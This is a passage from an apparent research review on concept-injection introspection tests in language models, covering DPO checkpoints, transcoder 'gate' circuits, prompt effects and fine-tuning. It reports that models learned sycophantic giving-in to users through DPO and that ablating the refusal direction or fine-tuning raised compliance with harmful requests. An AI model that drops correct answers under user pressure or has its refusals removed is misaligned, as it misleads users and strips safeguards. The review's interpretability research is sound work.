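On Godet's disruption account, DPO could produce net detection without making the model any more sensitive to injections. If an injection merely confuses the model, it can have little effect on a base model that already says yes on 40% of trials. After DPO the default answer is a firm no, which the same confusion will sometimes turn into a yes. Earlier tests with opposite vectors count against this explanation for Gemma. Running the factual-question control on each checkpoint would test it for Olmo.

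Other evidence suggests that the model carries information about disturbances long before DPO. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations of one of two sentences in a prompt, or set some of those activations to zero at random, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B answered better than chance, and every later checkpoint was right more than 95% of the time.

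When Fornasiere and colleagues showed Olmo a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, the finished model rarely said yes. They traced this to DPO, which for random noise mainly raised the model's threshold for saying yes when it was uncertain, without lowering its sensitivity. The two kinds of test are not equivalent, because asking which sentence is disturbed already tells the model that one of them is, and random noise across every layer is a different kind of disturbance from a concept vector at one layer. Still, the result makes it unlikely that DPO has to build the ability to register a disturbance from nothing. It could instead connect information already in the network to a yes-or-no answer.

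### How the network gets from an injection to a yes

Macar and colleagues looked for this connection inside the post-trained Gemma model using transcoders, which are trained substitutes for the MLP blocks. A transcoder breaks a block's computation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

The injection enters at layer 37 of 62. In the next few layers, many features become more active as the injection grows stronger. The study calls these features "evidence carriers", and each responds to its own range of directions. Some are obviously related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, and in ordinary text they are active on interjections and changes of topic.

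The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group of features in layers 45 to 61, called "gates". A gate pushes the answer towards no and is most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, the most influential gate is active just before an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO". When enough evidence carriers are active, the gates become less active, the default no weakens, and the model can answer yes.

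Two steps are necessary because the gates become less active when a vector is injected in either of two opposite directions. A single feature can't produce this response from the injected vector, because it responds more to one direction and less to the opposite one. Many evidence carriers, each covering a different direction, can produce it together.

Correlations between features and answers would not show that this is how the model works, so the researchers intervened on the features directly:

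- **Turning the gates back on.** They left the injection in place but reset up to 200 gates to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- **Turning the gates off.** They made no injection but copied in the gate values from injection trials. The model then claimed an injection on up to 25.1% of trials.
- **Changing the features that favor yes.** The same interventions on the 200 features that push most strongly towards yes had almost no effect.
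- **Silencing the evidence carriers.** At strength 4, this roughly doubled the activity of the most influential gate.

The gate experiments are the most convincing, because a small number of features had a large effect in both directions. They also fit poorly with a simple push towards yes, since the model says yes when what made it say no is removed. The evidence for the carriers is more diffuse, because the researchers had to silence about 441,000 of them to cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying all of them into trials without an injection raised claims of detection to only about 10.5%. Intervening on that many features probably affects other computations too. When the researchers made the model name a concept, silencing the carriers cut its accuracy from 57.7% to 38.3%.

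In the base model, the most influential gate barely showed its characteristic pattern of high activity without an injection and low activity with one. This suggests that post-training developed the circuit rather than uncovering an existing one. However, the researchers analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the post-trained version, which may describe the base model less accurately and make any circuit there look weaker. A separate test replaced the output of whole layers and needed no transcoders. In the post-trained model, the MLP in layer 45 mattered most, and replacing its output cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No layer stood out in the base model, but that model's answers don't distinguish injection trials from control trials, so there was little for this test to find.

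### The Assistant role

Post-training also teaches a model to play the character of a helpful assistant that answers the user. If answering "no" by default is part of that character, detection should change when the model plays a different one. Macar and colleagues tested this on post-trained Gemma by rewriting the injection trial in several formats.

Detection was strongest in the normal chat format. It was weaker, but still clearly present and free of false positives, when the researchers removed the special formatting, dropped the roles, or had the "user" report the injections. The model produced false positives in two other formats: a dialogue between a researcher, Alice, and an AI, Bob, and a request to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

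The base model may give so many false positives because it continues the prompt as it would a story, and a story about an AI whose thoughts a scientist may be altering is more interesting if the AI notices something. The researchers tested the base model with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, but this format alone doesn't explain the false positives, since the post-trained model gave none in a similar plain-text format. Post-training seems to have taught Gemma to avoid false positives, and this carries over to plain text and even to reversed roles, but not to fiction.

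### Why unrelated training might produce detection

The domain results do not suggest that the preference data have to mention injected thoughts, and a model can learn something from DPO that no single example shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) documents a clear case in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model gave it up 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Only 11 examples in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in wrongly.

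The behavior came from a difference between the models that wrote the answers. For about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in to users far less often, wrote the rejected one. DPO taught Olmo to be more like the first model and less like the second, including in ways that had nothing to do with the prompts. Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO.

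The ablations for detection follow the same pattern, so detection might also pass from the stronger Qwen model to Olmo, though it seems unlikely that the whole ability could. A habit of giving in to users can leave faint traces in text, but Qwen's answers about code or science probably don't contain much information about how its network responds to a concept vector.

Restraint could transfer to Olmo more easily. A very small model probably makes more unfounded claims than a large one, so training Olmo away from its answers could teach a general reluctance to make unsupported claims, which would explain the drop in false positives. If the network already registers disturbances after pretraining, as the noise experiments suggest, a disturbance might then serve as support and override the default "no". This explanation is speculative, and Macar and colleagues say they did not identify the mechanism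 behind the change. One could test it by repeating DPO with answers from different pairs of models, as Blank and colleagues did for 15 pairs, and checking whether Olmo's false positives and detections track those of the models that wrote the answers.

A change in refusals is another possible explanation. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper on the 7B model, found that DPO made Olmo less inclined to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma makes it report many more injections, so refusal can hide detection. Fewer refusals could help explain why the DPO checkpoint still reports some injections, but a model that refuses less should also say yes more often on control trials, and Olmo's false alarms on those trials disappeared after DPO.

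Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar benefit from contrast on ordinary tasks when they developed Olmo 3. Their reasoning model got worse when they trained it further to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The same reasoning became useful again when they paired it with much poorer examples and used the pairs for preference training. At that stage, the model apparently could learn more from the difference between good and bad answers than from the good answers alone.

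### How far the result generalizes

The evidence that DPO produces detection comes mainly from Olmo. Macar and colleagues also applied DPO to Gemma's base model, but their best result was +4.6 points, about an eighth of the official version's score. The β that worked best for Olmo, 0.1, gave −4.9 ± 3.3 points on Gemma. Even in Olmo, raising β to 0.5 removed the effect. Google's post-training must therefore include something that this short DPO run lacked, whether other methods, better data or much more training.

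The evidence for the circuit comes from Gemma, and the evidence for the individual stages comes from Olmo. No experiment has yet shown that DPO creates the gates. Looking for the gates in Olmo's four checkpoints would connect the two findings, but this requires transcoders for Olmo, which take a lot of compute to train.

Results from other models offer some support. The Claude base models that Lindsey tested also had many false positives, and none had a positive net score. Macar and colleagues later trained five finished models on pairs designed to counter the habit of denying inner states, and SFT on the same data again failed to reproduce the effect of DPO. SFT can teach detection when the training examples include actual injections, but SFT on ordinary assistant answers didn't produce detection as a side effect, whereas contrastive training did.

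*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the blog post that reported the null result, suggests that the important part of Anthropic's post-training is probably the character it gives Claude. The Olmo results show that ordinary preference data can produce some detection without Anthropic's methods. But Olmo's DPO checkpoint detected and named only 3.5% of injections, so reaching Claude's level may require more than that. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that detection reports from open models are not introspection. If that is right, the checkpoints show how a model learns to give accurate yes-or-no answers about injections, but not how it becomes aware of its own states.

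The effect of DPO may also depend on which models wrote the answers in the preference data. In Tülu 3 8B, another model with public checkpoints from each stage, Blank and colleagues found that the official DPO stage slightly reduced the tendency to give in to users. When they replaced the answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that tendency. Running the injection test on both versions would show whether detection needs only a contrast between better and worse answers, or a contrast between particular models. An 8B model may be too small to give a clear result, but the same experiment would work on any larger model whose developer publishes its SFT checkpoint and preference data.

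## Ability that standard tests miss and training can add

A model can score low on an injection test because it lacks the ability, because post-training taught it to deny having inner states, or because it has never practiced this kind of report. To find out which, researchers have weakened trained habits in finished models, read the network's state before its last layers, changed the prompt, and trained models directly on injections. All of these methods have raised scores, some by a lot. It is harder to tell whether the models already had the ability.

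### Weakening refusals

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and many also learn to say that, as AIs, they have no thoughts. Macar and colleagues suspected that this refusal behavior was suppressing reports of injections, so they weakened the refusal direction in the finished version of Gemma 3 27B. At injection strength 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of injections that the model detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

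The researchers compared the two versions at an injection strength that makes the gain look larger. They used strength 2 because the altered model lost coherence under stronger injections. At that strength, net detection rose by 46 points, from 10.8 in the ordinary model to 56.5 in the altered one. But the ordinary model reaches 38 points at strength 4, and the gain over that score is only about 18 points.

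The altered model may not be any better at detecting injections. Its true and false positive rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. The ordinary model would have the same sensitivity at strength 2 if its underlying false positive rate were about 0.1%, and a rate that low would usually produce no false positives in a few hundred control trials. A lower threshold for answering yes could therefore explain the whole change. In that case, the ordinary model could already distinguish injection trials from control trials about as well, but it seldom answered yes.

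Inside the network, weakening the refusal direction left the main "gate" feature, which keeps the answer at no by default, working much as before. But some of the features that normally carry evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection. Macar and colleagues suggest that the weakening may also let the model reach a yes through pathways that the ordinary model doesn't use.

When they repeated the experiment on four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the largest gain in net detection at any setting ranged from 14.6 points in Olmo 3.1 32B to 58.2 in Gemma. Weakening a random direction by the same amount mostly gave no gain. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten control trials and the largest gain is the best of many settings. At strength 2, the average gain across layers was negligible in Olmo. Refusal training therefore seems to hide much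 of the detection ability in some models and very little in others.

### Training models to affirm inner states

Macar and colleagues also used DPO to train five finished models not to deny having inner states. In one set of about 1,000 pairs, the preferred answer affirmed having inner states such as emotions, and the rejected answer denied them. In another set, the preferred answer claimed more cautiously that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling.

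At injection strength 2, the cautious version raised net detection in all five models and the direct version in four, while false positives stayed near zero. Training only on emotional language made models claim many injections that had not happened, and training only on tentative language had no effect. The models improved when the preferred answers contradicted the usual denial, but not when only the tone changed.

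Nobody knows whether the affirming answers are true. The training can't have taught Gemma to describe its emotions accurately, because no one could check the descriptions. It probably worked by removing a reason to answer no. Gemma and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained the most, and Olmo gained the least, as it also had when the researchers weakened the refusal direction.

### How common denial is

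If denial hides detection, differences in denial between models could look like differences in introspection. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured denial in 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 developers. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment" and responded to it. It then described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales, such as one from automatic to intentional.

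Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in 18.0% of the later surveys. The rates varied widely by developer. Both when first asked and in the survey, models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family gave denials in 82% to 95% of conversations, and those in the OLMo 2 family in 82% to 87%. Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% of conversations but experience in 85% of surveys, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0% and 50%.

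DeTure argues that developers train models to misrepresent their own states. The data don't fully support this, because supplying a writing prompt on request doesn't show that a model has preferences, and the survey didn't observe any model's training. DeTure acknowledges that the benchmark measures whether a model's statements about itself are coherent, not whether they are accurate. A high denial rate therefore doesn't show that a model introspects poorly, since its denials of experience may be correct. Models that affirm experience may only be repeating what people write about themselves.

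The survey is still useful for comparing models, because a test that asks about "thoughts" suits a Llama model better than a model trained to reject the word. Sonnet 4.5 came out after Opus 4.1, so its figure also makes it less likely that denial disappears from newer Claude models.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether the 32-billion-parameter, code-tuned version of Qwen2.5 can detect injected concepts, even though it nearly always denies detecting them. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply. Their test is stricter than Lindsey's in one respect, because they removed the vector before asking about it. As a model reads a conversation, it stores information about each position that later positions can look up through attention. A correct answer must therefore come from this stored information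 rather than from an ongoing injection.

They also fixed the opening of the answer as "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Ordinary sampling would miss this change because the model would say no almost every time.

To see what happened earlier in the network, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the state h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

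p(ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ))).

Here norm rescales the state, W converts it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if the network ended at that layer.

The researchers injected the concept into layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injection and control trials first appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

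The evidence of detection is the difference in the probability of "yes" between trials with and without an injection, not the high probability at layer 60 alone. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Theia Vogel's blog post about an earlier version of the experiment, reports a smaller rise in "yes" in the later layers even without an injection. The last layers reduced that rise too, so they suppress false claims as well as true ones. Vogel also warns that the logit lens can mislead, because a state in the middle of the network is not yet in the form that the output step expects. For both reasons, the drop in "yes" in the last layers doesn't mean that the model decided on "yes" and then concealed it.

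Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the fading but tested none of them. Post-training may penalize claims of unusual abilities, pretraining text may make such claims unlikely, or the model may answer no by default to unfamiliar questions. The base versions of Gemma and Olmo freely claim injections, which favors the post-training explanation, but nobody seems to have run this test on Qwen's base model.

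### Changing the prompt

The researchers then added a document to the first message. The document explained how a transformer can access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% on injection trials, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% on control trials.

A lower threshold could explain the refusal result, but it can't easily explain this one. If we treat the probabilities as detection and false positive rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. The first value is imprecise because both rates are close to zero, but under the standard formula, changing the threshold alone could not separate two nearly identical rates this widely. The document must affect how much information from the injection is available, or how the model uses it in its answer.

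The injection also covered the document, so a longer message meant more altered text, and this could matter on its own. To check, the researchers replaced the document with meaningless filler of the same length. In Vogel's example with the concept "cat", the probability of "yes" was 53% with the document and 4% with the filler, so length explains little of the gain there. But when the researchers only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the filler worked better than any real document, giving 84% accuracy. Accuracy here averages the rates of correct answers on injection and control trials, so guessing gives 50%.

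The description of the experiment did not have to be true either. With the document included, the model was 70% accurate when the prompt correctly described an injection and 84% accurate when it falsely said that someone had fine-tuned the model's parameters. The model could apparently detect an effect of the injection without identifying its cause. The question about a salient concept is easier to answer without introspection, because a leftover effect of the injected concept might make "yes" a likely answer even if the model had no information that it had been altered.

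The control questions are evidence against a general push towards "yes". The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift on an evenly balanced question, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to nearly 99%, but such questions moved by at most 8 percentage points. Plain factual questions are a much weaker control, since the same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.08%. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they moved more than the introspective question did. The injection seems to affect uncertain answers in ways that nobody has fully explained.

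### Measuring what the model knows about the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They shuffled the list between trials, so making the word "death" more likely would not by itself make the right number more likely. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the concept:

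I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))].

X is the injected concept, Y is the model's choice, and the sum covers every pair of concept and choice. If the choices are unrelated to the injections, every fraction equals 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the information is 0 bits. If the choices are always right, the information is about 3.2 bits.

The document raised this measure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about four instead of about six. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, or about three remaining concepts. Under that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". A score in bits also gives credit for consistent mistakes, such as always choosing "truth" when the concept was "love", so it isn't a rate of correct answers.

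Prompts that produced more yes answers on injection trials also tended to produce more information about the concept (r = 0.68). But a prompt can raise the share of yes answers on all trials without making the model more accurate, so the correlation may not mean that both results depend on one ability. Mutual information was highest under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that naming a concept doesn't establish recognition.

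### The same prompts in larger models

Two larger models responded very differently to the document. The table gives their accuracy when the prompt described an injection.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did best without the document and worst with it. Its score with the document was below 50%, which is worse than guessing, so the document did more than hide its ability. All three models showed the same fading in the last layers, but detection was only weakly linked to information about the concept in the two larger models.

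Within Qwen, the larger model did better in both columns, which is some evidence that size helps, although the two models also differ in post-training (only the smaller one is code-tuned). Across families, the ranking depends entirely on the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, yet with any of the five added documents it was 79% to 94% accurate in this test. A low score under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability, and comparing models under a single prompt may be unfair to some of them.

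Llama's good score without any document fits its very low rate of denial in DeTure's survey. The link is only suggestive, because the survey and the injection tests used different Qwen models, and a low rate of denial doesn't explain why the document lowered Llama's score.

### One trained vector

Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma to report injections, while limiting what it could learn to a single vector b. The model adds b to the output of the MLP in one layer:

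MLP output → MLP output + b.

They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. The target answer was "yes" plus the name of the concept on injection trials, and "no" on control trials. They then tested it on 100 new concepts. With the vector at layer 29, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 54.7 points. There were still no false positives.

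To rise by 74.7 points, the detection rate must have started at about 25% or lower, which is below the 38% that Gemma averaged over all 500 concepts at its best layer and strength. This lower starting point probably accounts for part of the gain.

The result is nevertheless strong evidence that Gemma already had much of what it needed to detect injections. The vector b is the same on every trial, so the rest of the network, whose parameters didn't change, had to distinguish trials with an injection from those without. The vector also improved detection of injections made in layers above its own, where it can't have acted on the injected vector directly.

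A constant vector can do more than lower a threshold, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly. Adding the vector made the main gate less active and gave features in the late layers more influence on the answer. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when there is something to report, but given the change in the late layers, it may have put existing features to a new use.

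### Training models to report brief injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) gave models much more freedom to learn. They fine-tuned seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injections made only at the last token of the prompt. They used LoRA, which can add tens of millions of parameters to a model of this size. The models were trained on 500 concepts, and the table shows results for 121 others.

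| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |

No trained model gave a false positive on trials without an injection. The larger model scored higher after training in both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 pairs, but the 9B Gemma model outscored the 70B Llama model. Scores before training did not predict scores afterwards. Llama 3 8B started highest and ended lowest, while Gemma started at zero and reached 90.8%. If training mainly revealed an ability that the models already had in different amounts, we might expect starting and final scores to be related, although starting scores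 this low are hard to rank.

The trained ability was also narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on vectors that had the same length as the training vectors but were computed by other methods. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors with a similarity of 0.86 to the training type triggered detection 91% of the time, those with 0.70 did so 64% of the time, and those with 0.29 only 1% to 3%. The researchers call this a geometric detector rather than a general anomaly detector.

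Part of this narrowness came from the training data, which taught the model to report one class of vectors rather than any change to its activations. One training example in eight injected a random vector, and the target answer was that there had been no injection. The trained Gemma model gave that answer for 94% of random vectors, which the study counts as success. But the random vectors did alter the model's activations, so the answer was false as a report on tampering.

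Some models lost general ability. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the learned change at 90% of its strength recovered part of the loss without reducing detection. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without an injection.

Detecting an injected vector also didn't help the models resist it, so detection and correction seem to be separate skills. When the researchers injected vectors that favored a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma model gave that answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before training. Untrained models more often produced nonsense under strong injections, whereas trained ones stayed fluent and followed the vector.

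### Introspection fine-tuning

Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models on sentence localization, in which the model reads ten sentences and gives the number of the one where a concept was injected. Their method, introspection fine-tuning, varied the sentence, concept, strength and layer, and rewarded only the correct number. The table shows accuracy on concepts held out from training, averaged over layers and strengths, compared with 10% for guessing.

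| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model gained the most, partly because of the experiment's design. Training used injections only in the first 16 layers, which is all of the 1B model but only part of the 3B model (28 layers) and the 8B model (32 layers). The evaluation covered all depths. If training raised accuracy to 60.6% at the depths it covered and left it at 10% elsewhere, the average would be about 40% for the 3B model and 38% for the 8B model. Uneven coverage could therefore account for roughly three quarters of their shortfall.

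Training raised the 1B model's best score across all tested settings from 15.4% to 100%. The larger models already scored 100% at their best settings before training, and training widened the range of settings at which they succeed.

Hahami and colleagues tested transfer by asking the models which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task absent from training. In the version of training that also taught the model to name the concept, the 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing. At its best setting, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, which can't plausibly be luck, so some ability transferred, but only to some settings. The averages for the 3B and 8B models stayed below chance.

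The choice of training vectors mattered too. The 1B model reached only 14.9% on sentence localization when trained with random vectors instead of concept vectors. Always injecting at the same layer gave 28.2%. Training slightly reduced general ability, with MMLU falling from 49.1% to 46.7% in the 1B model and from 69.6% to 67.7% in the 8B model.

Training on this task also keeps its main weakness as a test of introspection, because every prompt still said that there was an injection.

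### Revealing an ability or installing one

Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) raises a similar concern about learned shortcuts. The seriousness of the concern depends on what a method adds to the model.

| Method | What it adds | Uses injections in training |
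|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | No parameters | No |
| Weakening the refusal direction | No parameters | No |
| DPO on answers affirming inner states | Millions of parameters | No |
| Single trained vector | 5,376 numbers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on injections | Millions of parameters | Yes |

A prompt can't add a new mechanism to a model's parameters, so the computation that produced Qwen's better answers must already have been available. This conclusion is slightly less certain for weakening refusals, which removes part of the model's normal processing and so could change how the rest works. The argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning on injections, which could build a detector from scratch.

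Such a detector could be very simple. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show this by treating ordinary activations as random variation around an average. If h is the current activation, μ its expected value, Σ a matrix describing its usual variation and v the injected direction, the best test for an injection computes

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and reports one when s exceeds a threshold. In words, it subtracts the expected activation, allows for normal variation, and measures how far the remainder points along v. The ratio of signal to noise is α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), so it grows in proportion to the injection strength α. A network needs only a weighted sum to compute s once it has estimated the expected activation, and gradient descent is very good at finding weighted sums. High accuracy after fine-tuning therefore gives little evidence of what the model could do before.

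In the trained Gemma 2 model, different injected vectors turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the later layers, and that direction leads to a report. The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, but the resulting direction doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude from this that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation. That seems right, but the existing computation only carried a disturbance forward in a regular way and didn't enable the model to report it. The untrained model therefore didn't meet the definition of introspection used here, which requires the internal state to cause a report.

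Random vectors failed in Hahami and colleagues' training, which also suggests that fine-tuning builds on something already in the model. If fine-tuning could teach a model to detect any disturbance equally well, random vectors should have worked too. Concept vectors lie along directions that the network already uses, so later layers can probably carry them to the answer more easily.

These results complicate Lindsey's suggestion to give every model a little introspection training before comparing them. The training would reduce differences in denial and practice, but it would add differences in how easily each model learns the task. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiment, results after training ranged from 43% to 95%. Training just one constant vector would limit how much a model could learn. Researchers could train one for every model size in a family, in both the base and finished versions.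 If Gemma's base model improved as much as the finished one, its post-training would have contributed little beyond a readiness to report. A difference that grew with size would be better evidence for an effect of scale than any of the scores before training.

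## Predicting one's own answers and knowing one's own limits

Outsiders can't run concept injection on most commercial models, but other tests require only questions and answers. A researcher can ask a model how it would respond to a prompt, what preferences it acquired in fine-tuning, or how likely it is to be right, and then compare the reply with what the model does. These tests cover many more models, including recent ones. But a correct reply may not come from the model's internal state, because the model can often guess it from general knowledge.

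### Predicting one's own behavior

In an early test of this kind, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) described a prompt to a model and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the prompt itself and recorded its answer. They asked for a property rather than the whole answer because a model could produce the whole answer by simply responding to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

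Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could learn to predict its own answers from examples of its behavior alone, without any access to its own states. To test for this, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples.

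| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general capability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't remove the advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. GPT-4o's predictions about itself also changed when its behavior did. After it was further fine-tuned on 1,000 of Claude's answers, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, although the new training included no predictions.

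GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that it lacks the general capability for the task. They suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out what it would say and then extracting the property it was asked about. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". GPT-3.5 could have failed at the second step even if it had full access to the result of the first. More capable models may therefore do better on this test because they are better at two-step reasoning.

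Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of their long answers, since a network can't compute a whole long answer internally before it writes the first word. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response.

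Llama showed no self-advantage in another case that matters more in practice, predicting whether a challenge or a hint from the user would sway its answer. After training, it predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. The training consistently helped on only one other test of self-knowledge, which closely resembled the training task.

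If the simulation account is right, the successful predictions meet the definition of introspection used here, because the internally computed answer causes the report. This is a narrow form of introspection, since the model reports what it would say without explaining why.

### Whether a similar model would do as well

Llama and GPT-4o differ in data, design and training, and one might predict the other badly for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that controls for the similarity between models.

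They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The researchers also asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and computed a second preference from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model's replies draw on its own sentence probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. The 21 open models ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and included copies of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random starting points.

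A model's replies matched another model's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and its replies matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even for random strings of words, where there is no correct answer.

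Model size affected the accuracy of the replies but not the self-advantage. Models below 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately through their probabilities than when asked, while larger models did better when asked. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no sign of privileged access even when they considered only the largest models. Measuring only the accuracy of the replies might have led them to mistake better knowledge of grammar for better self-knowledge.

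The test has a weakness too, because its questions are about English rather than the model. A model that could read its own probabilities might still answer from what it has learned about grammar instead. The null result is therefore stronger evidence that models don't consult their probabilities by default than that they can't. Binder and colleagues asked explicitly about the model's own behavior and trained it to answer. Repeating their experiment with two near-identical copies of Llama would show how much of the 16.7-point advantage comes from similarity.

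Some models have a self-advantage even without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave a range of models four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of their own answer
- predicting how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- recognizing which of several paraphrased questions had produced one of their answers
- guessing a secret word from clues they had written themselves

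On average, the models did better at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021).

The scores don't clearly rise with model strength. Google's Gemini Flash models averaged 61.5%, 62.4% and 62.6% over three generations. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by about 5 points, but the 405B Hermes 4 came last at 55.8%, 11 points behind a 70B Llama. It isn't entirely clear what the scores measure, because the paper's text describes Qwen3-235B as considerably worse at self-prediction than any other model, while its table ranks it fourth of ten. Stronger models don't consistently lead under either interpretation.

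The averages also include the clue-guessing task, on which every model scored above 90%, probably because good clues let any competent reader guess the word. Naphade and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, so the objection from the grammar study also applies to the self-advantage they reported.

Naphade and colleagues' result for GPT-5.2 seems to go beyond the short answers of the earlier work. The model had to predict, without reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each side of a dilemma after reasoning step by step. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that the model has hidden access to its longer-term behavior. A simpler explanation may be that mentioning careful reasoning in the prompt makes the model answer more cautiously, which would bring its prediction closer to the reasoned answer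 without any self-prediction.

### Describing trained preferences

Fine-tuning can give a model a new disposition that the training data never describes. The experimenter then knows what a correct self-description would be, and the model can't have copied it from text it was trained on.

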